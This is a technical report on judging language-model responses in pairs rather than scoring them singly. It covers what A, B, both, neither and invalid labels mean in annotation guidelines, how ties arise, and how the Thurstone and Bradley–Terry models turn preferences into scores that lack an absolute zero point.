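# Choosing between two model responses instead of scoring each: A, B, both or neither

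## Judging one response at a time and judging two together

Developers of language models need to know how good their models' responses are. A program can sometimes check a response, for example by running the code in it. Other responses, such as essays or advice, need a reader to judge them. The reader may be an *annotator*, a person who labels responses, or a *judge model*, a language model that labels them in place of a person.

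A judge can look at one response or at two. An *absolute score* is a judgement of one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, without comparing it with another. A *pairwise comparison* is a judgement of two responses to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction) relative to each other.

The two responses are usually called A and B. In a *forced choice*, the annotator must pick one of them. Other schemes allow a *tie*, which is any label that prefers neither response. A tie can mean that the two are equally good, equally bad or too close to tell. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two equally good responses to a prompt that asked for a sentence with the words "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit". One response had a girl in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, and the other warned against jumping in without a swimsuit. Annotators in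 that study could also answer "both good" or "both bad", and Boubdir and colleagues counted both answers as ties.

Judge models work in the same two ways, and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) has prompts for both. For a score, the judge model reads one solution to a problem and returns a number from 0.0 (certainly wrong) to 1.0 (certainly correct). For a comparison, it reads two solutions and replies "A", "B" or "TIE" to indicate which is more likely to have the correct final answer. Each comparison runs twice with the order swapped, because a judge model's choice can depend on which solution comes first.

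Swapping the order can also produce ties by itself. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026), the judge model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to name a single winner on each of 1,000 test cases, once in each order. A case counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order, so none of the ties came from the judge rating two answers as equal.

### One question and four answers

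Suppose a user asks, "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?" The boiling point falls with height because air pressure does. A table from Colorado State University Extension gives 193 °F, a little over 89 °C, at 10,000 feet (3,048 metres), so "about 90 °C" is right. Here are four possible answers, with scores from two imaginary annotators, one lenient and one strict, who know the physics equally well.

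| Answer | Text | Lenient score (1–7) | Strict score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | "About 90 °C." | 6 | 4 |
| Explained | "About 90 °C, because the air pressure is lower up there and water then boils at a lower temperature." | 7 | 5 |
| Sea-level | "100 °C." | 3 | 1 |
| No-boil | "Water cannot boil at that height." | 1 | 1 |

Now the same two annotators compare three pairs, under forced choice.

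| Pair | Lenient choice | Strict choice | Gap in lenient scores | Gap in strict scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare and explained (both correct) | Explained | Explained | 1 | 1 |
| Bare and sea-level (one correct) | Bare | Bare | 3 | 3 |
| Sea-level and no-boil (both wrong) | Sea-level | Sea-level | 2 | 0 |

The annotators gave the same bare answer a 6 and a 4 because they disagree about what a 4 means. Their comparisons match on every pair, but someone who sees only the scores may conclude that they disagree about the facts. The strict annotator also gave both wrong answers a 1, the lowest score, though "100 °C" is at least true at sea level. Comparing the two answers directly recovers that difference.

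Together, the three choices rank the four answers (explained, bare, sea-level, no-boil) but don't show which ones are acceptable. Each choice records only that one answer was preferred to another, so four wrong answers, each worse than the last, would produce the same three labels. Anyone who had only the last pair would see a false answer recorded as the winner.

Allowing ties doesn't necessarily distinguish two correct answers from two wrong ones, because an annotator may find the answers in each pair equally useful and mark both pairs as ties.

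### What the judgements are for

Comparison became so common because of its use in training. A *reward model* learns from human or machine judgements to give each response a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. This recipe is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

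The reward model learns from comparisons but gives each response a single number. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers often reduce each judgement to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, discarding any record of how much better the chosen one was, and the reward model learns to give the chosen response the higher number. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the effect on the language model, roughly, as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of the others. In the boiling-water example, "100 °C" enters the training data once as a chosen response and once as a rejected one. If the data contained only the pair of wrong answers, nothing in it would teach the reward model to give "100 °C" a lower number.

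RLHF is now one of several components of this stage of training, according to Lambert. Another is a newer method that rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check. Preferences still matter most for qualities that automatic checks can't measure, such as tone and style.

Comparing responses in pairs is also a way to rank models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced a public site where a visitor puts one question to two anonymous models, votes for the response they prefer and only then learns which models wrote them. The site gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. Comparing every pair takes much more work as models are added, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring each response alone avoids this, but Zheng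 and colleagues warn that replacing the judge model may shift its scores, probably more than it would shift its comparisons.

Developers can also compare a new version of a model with the old one. The same 2023 paper compares LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. Both could answer a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds (the money supply increases). Asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as the judge model, preferred Vicuna-13B. Standard benchmarks at the time could not effectively tell such pairs apart, which was a large part of the argument for asking about preferences.

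### From handwriting to backflips

The theory of judging two things together comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. An observer looks at two specimens and decides which is better. Thurstone allowed no "equal" judgements, so this was a forced choice.

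Thurstone based his measurement on people's inconsistency: the same observer, looking at the same pair on another day, may choose differently. Two specimens lie far apart on the scale if one wins 99 comparisons in 100, and close together if it wins 55. A formula turns the proportion into a distance. The scale has no natural zero, so Thurstone picked one specimen as the origin. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later called the unit of measurement in his law of comparative judgment "frankly subjective", and he valued the law partly because it still allowed checks of internal consistency.

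The 1927 paper reports no trial of comparison against rating, and it starts from the fact that people's comparisons vary. That makes it an odd source for the view that people are more consistent when they compare than when they rate, though researchers now cite it for that.

Ninety years later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train software agents. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward that rises when the agent does well, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. A backflip, for example, is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joint angles. So the researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. People could also answer that the clips were equal or impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five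 seconds per pair on average. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the agent to maximise the reward that model predicted. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

Christiano and colleagues write that they asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found comparisons easier for people to give "in some domains". They also found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. They are reporting their experience, and they give no figures for how people did when they scored clips.

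They did run a related test without people, in which a program that knew the true reward supplied either comparisons or exact totals. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because the true rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better. The test measured how well a learning algorithm used each format, so it doesn't show which one suits people.

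Other researchers then applied the method to text. Lambert lists summarisation and instruction-following among the early successes, and the method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

### The usual case and the usual complaint

People who favour comparison make two main claims for it, both of which experiments can check.

One advantage of comparing two responses is that annotators need no shared scale, so a lenient annotator and a strict one don't have to agree on what a 4 means. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) states the common view that comparisons are simpler than absolute scores and that different annotators agree more often when making them. Boubdir and colleagues write more cautiously that pairwise evaluation is "often considered" less subjective and more consistent.

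Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, regard the human finding as old and well replicated, but they caution that most research on comparison and scoring concerns text quality and takes human preference as the standard of correctness. If comparisons match that standard better than scores do, the reason could be that comparing is easier or that a comparison is more like the standard itself, and it is hard to tell which without an outside answer key.

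Their own experiment has such a key, taken from professionally coded election manifestos. Seven language models answered questions about how much emphasis eight political parties in Japan and South Korea placed on various issues. The models were right 58.1% of the time when asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. They were right only 22.4% of the time when asked to place a single party on a four-level scale, which is worse than the 37.9% from always giving the same answer. When the prompt supplied the coded levels, placement accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts. The models were recalling facts rather than judging text, so the result applies to annotators only by analogy. Still, it shows that an order can be reliable even when the levels assigned to each item are not.

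The other claim is that comparison reveals small differences that separate scores miss, as with the strict annotator's two 1s. Zheng and colleagues make this point about judge models. However, the small difference may be irrelevant. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judge models for speech, in part by adding a second of silence to each end of a recording. One judge's scores hardly changed, but in pairwise comparison its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069, so it nearly always chose the unpadded one. Other judges gave mixed results or many ties, so this preference isn't general, but it shows that a comparison can depend on a difference that hardly affects separate scores.

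The usual complaint against comparison is that the better of two responses may still be bad. Some judge prompts are written to guard against this. The pairwise prompt in *Open Rubric System* (2026) tells the judge model to first define the limits that no answer to the question may cross, including the facts it must not get wrong. If A and B differ on one of these, the judge must treat the difference as a veto and give the largest possible gap in score. That should settle the comparison between the bare answer and "100 °C". It seems to help much less with the two wrong answers, because both get the central fact wrong and the veto, as worded, applies to differences between them. "100 °C" could still win, and a developer who saw only the winning label would not know that both answers had failed.

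## What guidelines mean by A, B, both, neither and invalid

An annotator comparing two responses may have four labels to choose from: A, B, both or neither. These labels have two possible readings, which can give different results for the same pair.

On the *acceptability reading*, the annotator decides for each response whether it is good enough. "A" means that only A is acceptable, "B" that only B is, "both" that both are, and "neither" that neither is. The labels are the four possible outcomes of two yes-or-no judgements. Each judgement is absolute even though the annotator sees two responses, because whether A is good enough doesn't depend on B.

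On the *preference reading*, "A" means "A is better than B". An annotator who has no preference chooses "both" if the responses are equally good and "neither" if they are equally bad.

Here is how an annotator might label the three pairs of answers about boiling water at 3,000 metres, where "about 90 °C" is right.

| Pair | Acceptability reading | Preference reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bare and explained (both correct) | Both | Explained |
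| Bare and sea-level (one correct) | Bare | Bare |
| Sea-level and no-boil (both wrong) | Neither | Sea-level |

For the two correct answers, "both" doesn't show that the explained answer is better. "Explained" does, but someone who sees only that label can't tell whether the bare answer was also acceptable. For the two wrong answers, "neither" shows that both failed, but not that "100 °C" is slightly better. Choosing "100 °C" shows that it is better, but someone who sees only that choice can't tell that both answers failed.

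If two annotators each follow a different reading, they will still give the same label whenever one response is good and the other is bad, so training examples of that kind can't reveal the misunderstanding. It appears only when both responses are good or both are bad, and then it looks like a disagreement about the responses.

### Five sets of instructions

Guidelines often have annotators state a preference but also give them labels that partly belong to the acceptability reading. Two of the five projects compared here appeared earlier in this report. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and Boubdir and colleagues had annotators compare short texts. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (*PARIKSHA*, 2024) had workers in India use their smartphones to compare answers from 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Sencar, Beka and colleagues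 (*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, 2026) had three senior scholars compare answers from versions of an Arabic–English model meant to follow Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, 2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech from more than 1,900 listeners.

| Project | Options | Meaning of the labels without a winner | Later use |
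|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Left, right, tie, can't tell | Tie: the clips look about the same. Can't tell: the contractor doesn't understand a clip or finds it hard to evaluate. | A tie counts half for each clip. "Can't tell" leaves the data. |
| Boubdir and colleagues | A, B, both good, both bad | Both good: the texts follow the rules to a similar extent. Both bad: neither can fulfil the task or follow the rules. | Both labels become ties. |
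| Watts and colleagues | First, second, both equal | Both equal: both are useless, or the annotator can't analyse them. If both are good, the annotator must pick the better one. | The label becomes a tie. |
| Sencar and colleagues | A, B, Tie, Both Fail | Tie: both are of comparably high quality. Both Fail: neither is adequate, or both have serious errors. | Each label keeps its own percentage. |
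| Anand and colleagues | Model A, Model B, both good, both bad | The paper gives no definitions. | The labels feed a ranking and an analysis of separate qualities. |

The public voting site Chatbot Arena also has four buttons, with separate ones for a tie and for two bad responses.

Sencar and colleagues give the clearest definitions here, because a Tie is always between two good answers. Their labels still overlap, because "A is Better" applies when A is clearly preferable and Both Fail applies when neither answer is adequate. An annotator could find both "100 °C" and "Water cannot boil at that height" inadequate and still clearly prefer one. The instructions list some errors as critical, such as invented quotations or made-up statistics, and Both Fail is appropriate if both answers contain one. In other cases the annotator has to decide whether the preference or the failure matters more,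 and the label records only one of them.

The instructions from Boubdir and colleagues define "both good" as two texts that follow the rules to a similar extent, so two mediocre texts could also qualify. A winner doesn't have to be good either, because annotators are told to pick the text that follows the rules more closely, even if it doesn't follow them perfectly.

In one of their published examples, the prompt asks for a sentence with the words "groom", "cake", "cut" and "bride". The first text claims that "groom" and "bride" are terms for the head of a household, and that a "cutting" is a Buddhist ceremony. The second recommends grooming kits and never mentions a cake. The most important rule is to fulfil the task by putting all the words in one sentence. The first text does this if "cutting" counts as a form of "cut", which it probably does, since the instructions accept "swimmer" for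 "swim". An annotator who applied the rules in order would therefore choose the first text, even though it is nonsense.

Watts and colleagues require annotators to choose between two good answers but let them mark two useless ones as equal. For the boiling-water question, annotators must therefore choose between the bare answer and the explained one. The rule is less clear for the two wrong answers, because "Both are equal" is for answers that are "blunders or garbage" and unrelated to the prompt, and "100 °C" is wrong but related to it.

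The judge model in the same project, GPT-4, had different instructions. Its third option was for two responses that are both bad or equally good. If a person picks one of two good answers and GPT-4 picks the third option, both may have followed their instructions. The difference in instructions will then lower the measured agreement between people and the judge model. GPT-4's instructions should have made it more likely to pick ties between good answers, yet Watts and colleagues write that judge models pick fewer ties than people.

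Christiano and colleagues let contractors call a tie when both options failed. In one task the agent had to balance a pendulum, and the instructions warned contractors to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen. Two fallen pendulums therefore get the same label as two upright ones. This matters less for training a reward model, which was their purpose, because the model could learn from other pairs that upright is better than fallen. But someone who wanted to know how often the agent failed couldn't tell from the ties.

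Labels without definitions can be coded inconsistently, as in the study by Anand and colleagues. Listeners first gave an overall preference, then used the same four options to compare six qualities, such as intelligibility and expressiveness. To test whether these six answers could predict the overall preference, the researchers coded Model A and "both good" as 1, and Model B and "both bad" as 0. They describe a 1 as meaning that A did at least as well as B, but "both bad" also fits that description and was coded as 0.

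The coding makes much more sense on the acceptability reading, where 1 means that A was good enough and 0 means that it wasn't. A program trained on these numbers predicted the preferred system with 86.1% accuracy in languages it hadn't seen in training, so the numbers are useful, even though they don't measure quite what the description suggests. The screening test couldn't have clarified what the labels mean, because listeners had to tell a clean recording from a clearly degraded one, and the correct answer is the same on both readings.

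### How different judgements become the same tie

Researchers can lose the distinction between "both good" and "both bad" after annotators have made it. Two more pairs from Boubdir and colleagues illustrate this. In one, the prompt asked for a sentence with "sit", "car" and "backseat", and both models wrote the same correct sentence, "A man sits in the backseat of a car." In the other, the models had to write the next line of a conversation about a video game, and both just repeated parts of the introduction. Under the instructions, the first pair looks like "both good" and the second like "both bad", but the analysis would count each as a tie.

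Disagreement between annotators can also produce a tie. Boubdir and colleagues counted a tie when the two models got equal numbers of votes. They also averaged the annotators' votes and treated close results as ties, with a threshold of 0.2 for models from the same family and 0.1 for models from different families. Watts and colleagues had three annotators label each pair and took the majority label. If one chose the first answer, one the second and one "both are equal", the result was a tie, even though two of the three had a preference. Sencar and colleagues instead left such prompts out of their significance test.

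The headline result can depend heavily on which judgements are counted. Sencar and colleagues compared a baseline model with one that had also learned from about 2,800 answers written or approved by experts. The assessors preferred the new model in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. They marked 19.8% as Tie and 14.4% as Both Fail. The new model won 78% of the judgements that had a winner, but reporting only that figure would hide that assessors thought both answers had failed in one judgement out of seven. The real share of failed pairs may be higher, since an assessor who preferred one of two inadequate answers could have named it the winner.

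However, assessors apply different standards for Both Fail. On the same 150 pairs, one assessor used it for 32% of judgements and the other two for 6% and 5.3%. When they named a winner, they chose the new model 83%, 81% and 73% of the time. So they disagreed much more about what counts as a failure than about which model was better. The Both Fail label brings the problem of lenient and strict annotators into the comparison.

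These percentages are totals, and the assessors often disagreed about individual prompts. Fleiss' kappa for this comparison was 0.183, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement is probably about Both Fail. If two assessors prefer the same answer but one thinks both answers are inadequate, their labels differ and kappa falls.

How often assessors chose Both Fail also varied with who wrote the prompt. Over all three model comparisons in the study, one assessor chose it for 22% of pairs on prompts they had written and 4% of pairs on other people's. Another chose it less often on their own prompts (22.7%) than on other people's (35%). People may be stricter when they know exactly what a good answer should contain, but the second assessor's results don't fit that explanation, and Sencar and colleagues can't separate the effect of the prompts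 from that of the assessors.

### Should annotators have to choose?

Thurstone insisted on a forced choice, which has the advantage that every judgement gives some evidence about which response is better. Allowing ties also lets a tired annotator avoid choosing. Watts and colleagues told annotators to use "both are equal" only if necessary. They also asked for 20 to 35 seconds of spoken explanation with every label, so a tie didn't save much time.

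Another way to get fewer ties is to choose prompts on which the two models' responses differ most. Boubdir and colleagues estimated how different two responses were from the probabilities that models gave to their own words, and showed annotators the most different pairs first. The top fifth of pairs had up to 54% fewer ties than a random selection, although annotators could still declare a tie. However, the chosen prompts don't represent the whole set, so a developer who wants to know how often two models are equally good would need the other prompts too.

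Forced choice produces a winner even when there is no difference between the responses. Nobody can correctly say which of two identical sentences about a man in a car is better. Yet if three annotators choose at random, one sentence will always get a majority, and a quarter of the time the vote will be unanimous. With a hundred annotators, the near-even split would show that something was wrong, but few projects can afford a hundred judgements per pair.

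How much a tie option matters depends on the question. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, with A, B or tie as the options for each of five criteria. Ties made up 13.8% of the judgements of overall quality, 42.7% for relevance, 72.4% for truthfulness and 94.6% for safety. The safety figure is unsurprising if most responses to ordinary requests are harmless. A forced choice would have made annotators pick a "safer" response even when they saw no difference, and some of the resulting differences between models would not have been real. In about a tenth of the pairs, annotators preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another, so an overall tie could also come from advantages that cancel out.

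Annotators who can choose a tie must decide how big a difference has to be before it counts. Sencar and colleagues also compared their newly trained model with a version that had learned from preference pairs as well. All three assessors saw the same answers, but one called 50% of the comparisons ties, another 38% and the third 21.3%. Tie rates in the data from Mikhailov and colleagues vary even more, from 2.5% for naturalness in Hindi to 95.1% in French. Some of that gap could be real, because models may write equally natural French but unequally natural Hindi. However, different people judged the different languages, and they may also have had different ideas of a tie.

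For overall preference between models, a forced choice with several annotators per pair seems reasonable, since true ties are fairly rare and split votes can reveal them. For a narrow criterion such as safety, annotators should be able to mark a tie. In either case, the guidelines need a separate label or question for pairs in which both responses are bad.

### Slightly better and much better

Graded labels record how strong the preference is. They are less common than plain labels. In an overview of existing collections, Mikhailov and colleagues list only two that use graded labels, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. The latter also allows ties and has 40,476 pairs in 14 languages.

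A grade can show how much better one response is than the other. Going by their scores, both imaginary annotators would probably call the explained answer "slightly better" than the bare one, and the bare answer "much better" than "100 °C". With plain labels, a nice-to-have addition counts as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

Grades also remove some of the uncertainty about how large a preference must be before annotators report it. Sencar and colleagues tell assessors to choose A or B only when one answer is clearly preferable, and to choose Tie when two good answers differ only slightly. Watts and colleagues tell annotators to choose the better of two good answers. Annotators with the same slight preference between the bare and explained answers could therefore record a tie in one project and a winner in the other, whereas a grade of "slightly better" would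 fit in both.

The drawback of grading preferences is that annotators again need a shared scale, because one person's "slightly" may be another's "much". This is less serious than with absolute scores if researchers can use only the direction of the preference, which doesn't depend on the grade. But a grade still only compares the two answers. An annotator could reasonably decide that "100 °C" is much better than "Water cannot boil at that height", and someone who sees that strong preference might wrongly conclude that the first answer is good.

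### Four kinds of invalid

"Invalid" should mean there is no usable judgement. The reason for an invalid label determines whether researchers should repair the prompt, blame the model, find another annotator or run the judge model again.

**The prompt makes no sense.** Choosing "both bad" here would wrongly blame the models. It is best to find such prompts before annotators see any responses. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar check for training data. At least two reviewers inspected every template used to turn existing datasets into instructions, and a third decided when they disagreed. Reviewers could reject a template for grammatical or structural errors, very short or empty answers, or being nearly identical to another template. The project removed 50.2% of the English templates and 35.9% of the multilingual ones. Those figures include the duplicates,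 so they don't measure how many prompts were unintelligible, but they suggest that prompts need checking as well as responses.

**A response is broken.** It may stop in the middle of a sentence, contain gibberish or answer a different question. If the model wrote it that way, it should count against the model. If a program cut it short or put it in the wrong row, the judgement is invalid.

Annotators often can't tell which has happened. Watts and colleagues asked models to stay under 300 words and shortened longer answers themselves to make them easier to read on a phone. In one table, Boubdir and colleagues print a question about employers who underpay with an answer about a Toronto subway stop. The same answer appears in another of their tables under a question about a Mountie, so an error in preparing the tables seems more likely than one by the model.

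Projects differ in how they handle broken or poor responses. Sencar and colleagues gave assessors a notes field for truncated or corrupted responses, but assessors still had to choose one of the four labels. When Watts and colleagues had annotators score answers one at a time, they included a checkbox for gibberish that automatically gave the answer the lowest score. Boubdir and colleagues found that the model MPT-7B-instruct wrote poor responses on two whole datasets, and they left those datasets out of the experiments with that model. This saved annotators from reading a lot of bad text, but it removed some of the model's worst failures from its results.

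**The annotator can't judge.** The subject may be too specialised, or the important part may not be visible. Christiano and colleagues provide a "can't tell" label for such cases, for example when a pendulum is off the side of the screen, and discard those comparisons. For Atari games, they asked contractors to use the label only when truly confused. Watts and colleagues put "not able to analyse" under "both are equal", which records the uncertainty as a tie. This is a mistake because an annotator who doesn't understand two answers has given no evidence that they are equally good, and another annotator might see a large difference.

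**A program can't read the judge model's output.** The judge model may ignore the requested format or never reach a verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues use a program that looks for a verdict on each criterion and counts a missing or unreadable one as an error. When the judge models assessed all five criteria together, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave readable verdicts 100% of the time and GPT-5 99.9%, while the much smaller Phi-4-mini did so 62.7% of the time. Phi-4-mini therefore couldn't get more than 62.7% of the verdicts right, however good its judgement was.

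Counting invalid outputs as errors is fair when researchers are testing the judge model. If they are using the judge to compare two other models, there may be no right answer to mark it against. They could run the judge again and, if that fails, report the comparison as missing. Calling it a tie would make the two models look more similar than the evidence shows.

Reporting what was excluded is also important. Mikhailov and colleagues excluded 245 of their 2,450 pairs because annotators had rejected them. This is 10% overall, but the rate varied widely by language, with only 8 of the 1,250 English pairs excluded, compared with 97 of the 200 French pairs and 114 of the 200 Spanish pairs. The Spanish results therefore describe fewer than half of the original pairs, and those pairs may differ from the rejected ones.

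### Asking for preference and acceptability separately

A guideline can avoid the two readings by asking two kinds of question. These definitions would do it:

| Question | Answers | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Can you judge this pair? | Yes; no: prompt; no: display or file error; no: outside my knowledge | "No" means that you can't give a meaningful judgement, for the reason you select. A bad response from the model is not a reason. |
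| Is A acceptable? | Yes, no | "Yes" means that A meets the written minimum for the task. Ignore B. |
| Is B acceptable? | Yes, no | "Yes" means that B meets the same minimum. Ignore A. |
| Which is better? | A, B, no preference | Choose the response you would rather give the user, even if both are acceptable or neither is. |

If the judge is a model, the program that reads its output would add "unreadable" when it can't find all the answers. "Both" and "neither" are no longer labels, so nobody has to guess what they mean.

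The written minimum needs to be specific. Boubdir and colleagues give good examples in their notes on individual datasets. For example, a text must have all the required words in one sentence, but it may contain other sentences too. For the boiling-water question, the minimum could be a temperature within two degrees of the correct one. The bare and explained answers would then pass and the other two would fail, whatever the annotator thought of their style.

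Leaving aside pairs that nobody can judge, the last three questions have twelve possible combinations of answers. Four are inconsistent, such as accepting only A but preferring B, and a program could ask the annotator to check them. The old four labels can't distinguish all eight remaining combinations on either reading. On the acceptability reading, "both" covers three of them, because the annotator might prefer A, B or neither response. "Neither" also covers three, and "A" and "B" cover one each. On the preference reading, "A" and "B" cover three each, while "both" and "neither", which are ties, cover one each.

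Sencar and colleagues did something close to this when they collected their training data. Experts saw responses from three models together and marked each one as great, acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers then built preference pairs by matching an unacceptable response with either an acceptable one or one that an expert had written or approved. This gave them 5,386 pairs without a separate round of comparisons, and they knew that the losing response in every pair was inadequate. They didn't pair two acceptable responses, so a model can't learn from this data which of two good answers is better. Asking the experts directly which response they preferred would have provided that information.

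The separate questions take longer, and the answers may influence each other. An annotator who has just chosen A may be more willing to call it acceptable. Anand and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by locking the overall preference before listeners could see the questions about separate qualities. For acceptability, it is safer to have annotators judge A alone, then B alone, and give their preference last. The first response could still make the second look better or worse, so half the annotators should see B first.

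Annotators will also continue to disagree about what is acceptable, but fewer preferences will be lost as a result. The assessor who marked 32% of pairs as Both Fail may well have preferred one answer in many of them. With separate questions, that assessor could have failed both answers and still named the better one.

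## What comparisons can and cannot recover mathematically

An assessor who fails both answers and still names the better one has given an absolute judgement and a relative one. Most collections of preferences contain only the relative kind. Researchers turn these preferences into a score for each response using a statistical model, a formula that links how good the responses are to how often each one wins. The usual formulas depend only on the differences between these scores, so they cannot show whether any response is good enough to pass, however many comparisons researchers collect.

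### From wins to strengths

Thurstone explained people's inconsistent choices by assuming that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. These impressions form a bell curve around a typical value, the specimen's strength. In a comparison, the specimen that makes the better impression at that moment wins.

His full equation allows each specimen its own spread of impressions and lets the two impressions affect each other. An observer in a generous mood may rate both specimens higher than usual, or a very fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse. That leaves a lot of unknowns, so Thurstone also offered simpler versions. The simplest, Case V, gives every specimen the same spread and ignores any link between the two impressions. If the spread is the unit of measurement, then

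P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / √2)

where s_i and s_j are the strengths and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The √2 is there because the difference between two impressions varies more than either impression does. By this formula, a specimen that wins 55% of comparisons is 0.18 units ahead, and one that wins 99% is 3.29 units ahead.

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952, although Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces it back to a paper by Zermelo in 1929. It gives each item a positive number p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item with a 3 beats an item with a 1 three times in four. As Lambert explains, researchers often write p as e^s, so that the strength s can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s_i) then gives

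P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two items of equal strength each win half the time. A strength gap of 1 gives the stronger item 73% of the wins, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the model, a program looks for the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. With only two items, the gap is easy to calculate. If A wins 73 comparisons and B wins 27, the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.

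Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models as members of one family, in which the chance of winning is a function of the difference in strength. Thurstone uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ, and Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function. Both curves are S-shaped, and everything below about zero points and gaps applies to both models.

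### The missing zero point

Suppose three responses have strengths of 2, 1 and 0, and another three have strengths of 102, 101 and 100. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same win probabilities within each set, because those probabilities depend only on the differences in strength.

| Pair | Gap with strengths 2, 1, 0 | Gap with strengths 102, 101, 100 | Chance that the stronger one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
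| First and second | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Second and third | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| First and third | 2 | 2 | 88.1% |

If responses are compared only within two separate sets of three, no number of comparisons can show which set is better. The first three responses might be excellent and the other three terrible, or the reverse, and every prediction about those comparisons would be the same.

Researchers have to pick a zero by convention, as Thurstone did. Shah and colleagues make the strengths average zero. Chess ratings also need a convention, because the predicted results would stay the same if every player gained 1,000 points. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) gives the usual conversion from Bradley–Terry numbers to chess ratings, which includes an arbitrary starting value.

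Comparisons don't fix the absolute level of a reward model's rewards, because the training penalty depends only on the difference between the reward for the chosen response and the reward for the rejected one. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the training formula gives to the annotator's choice. If the chosen response is 1 ahead, the penalty is 0.31. If it is 3 ahead, the penalty is 0.05, and if it is 1 behind, the penalty is 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

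The problem is worse for reward models than for chess players because annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own zero. For example, the boiling-water question has two correct answers, while a second prompt, which asks for the capital of Australia (Canberra), has two wrong ones. Annotators prefer "Sydney" to "Paris" because it is at least in Australia. Here are two reward models that fit those preferences equally well.

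| Prompt | Answer | Reward from model 1 | Reward from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water | Explained (correct) | 2 | 2 |
| Boiling water | Bare (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| Capital of Australia | "Sydney" (wrong) | −3 | 6 |
| Capital of Australia | "Paris" (wrong) | −4 | 5 |

Both models have a gap of 1 on each prompt, so the penalties are identical, even though model 2 gives its two highest rewards to the wrong answers.

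This does little harm in the usual kind of reinforcement learning, where the aim is a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A language model asked the question about Australia can only choose among answers to that question. Adding 9 to all of their rewards raises the average by 9 whatever the model writes, so the best strategy doesn't change. Such a shift does matter if a developer uses the reward as a pass mark, for example by showing users only answers that score above 1, or concludes from average rewards that a model is better at geography than at physics.

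A real reward model uses the same network for every prompt. It may learn that factual errors lose on many prompts and lower the reward for them everywhere, so its rewards could be roughly comparable across prompts. But the comparisons don't require this and can't confirm it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, among other fixes for reward models, subtracting the running average from the rewards. This moves the average reward to zero, but an average answer may be good or bad.

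### Gaps come from disagreement

Annotators don't report how much better one response is than the other, so the models estimate the size of the gap from how often annotators disagree. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the Bradley–Terry gap is about 1, and if 99 choose A, it is about 4.6.

Suppose all 100 annotators prefer the explained answer about boiling water to the bare one, and all 100 prefer the bare answer to "100 °C". The explained answer wins because it adds a useful clause, while the bare answer wins because it is right and "100 °C" is wrong. Both results are 100 to 0, so they provide no basis in either model for estimating one gap as larger than the other.

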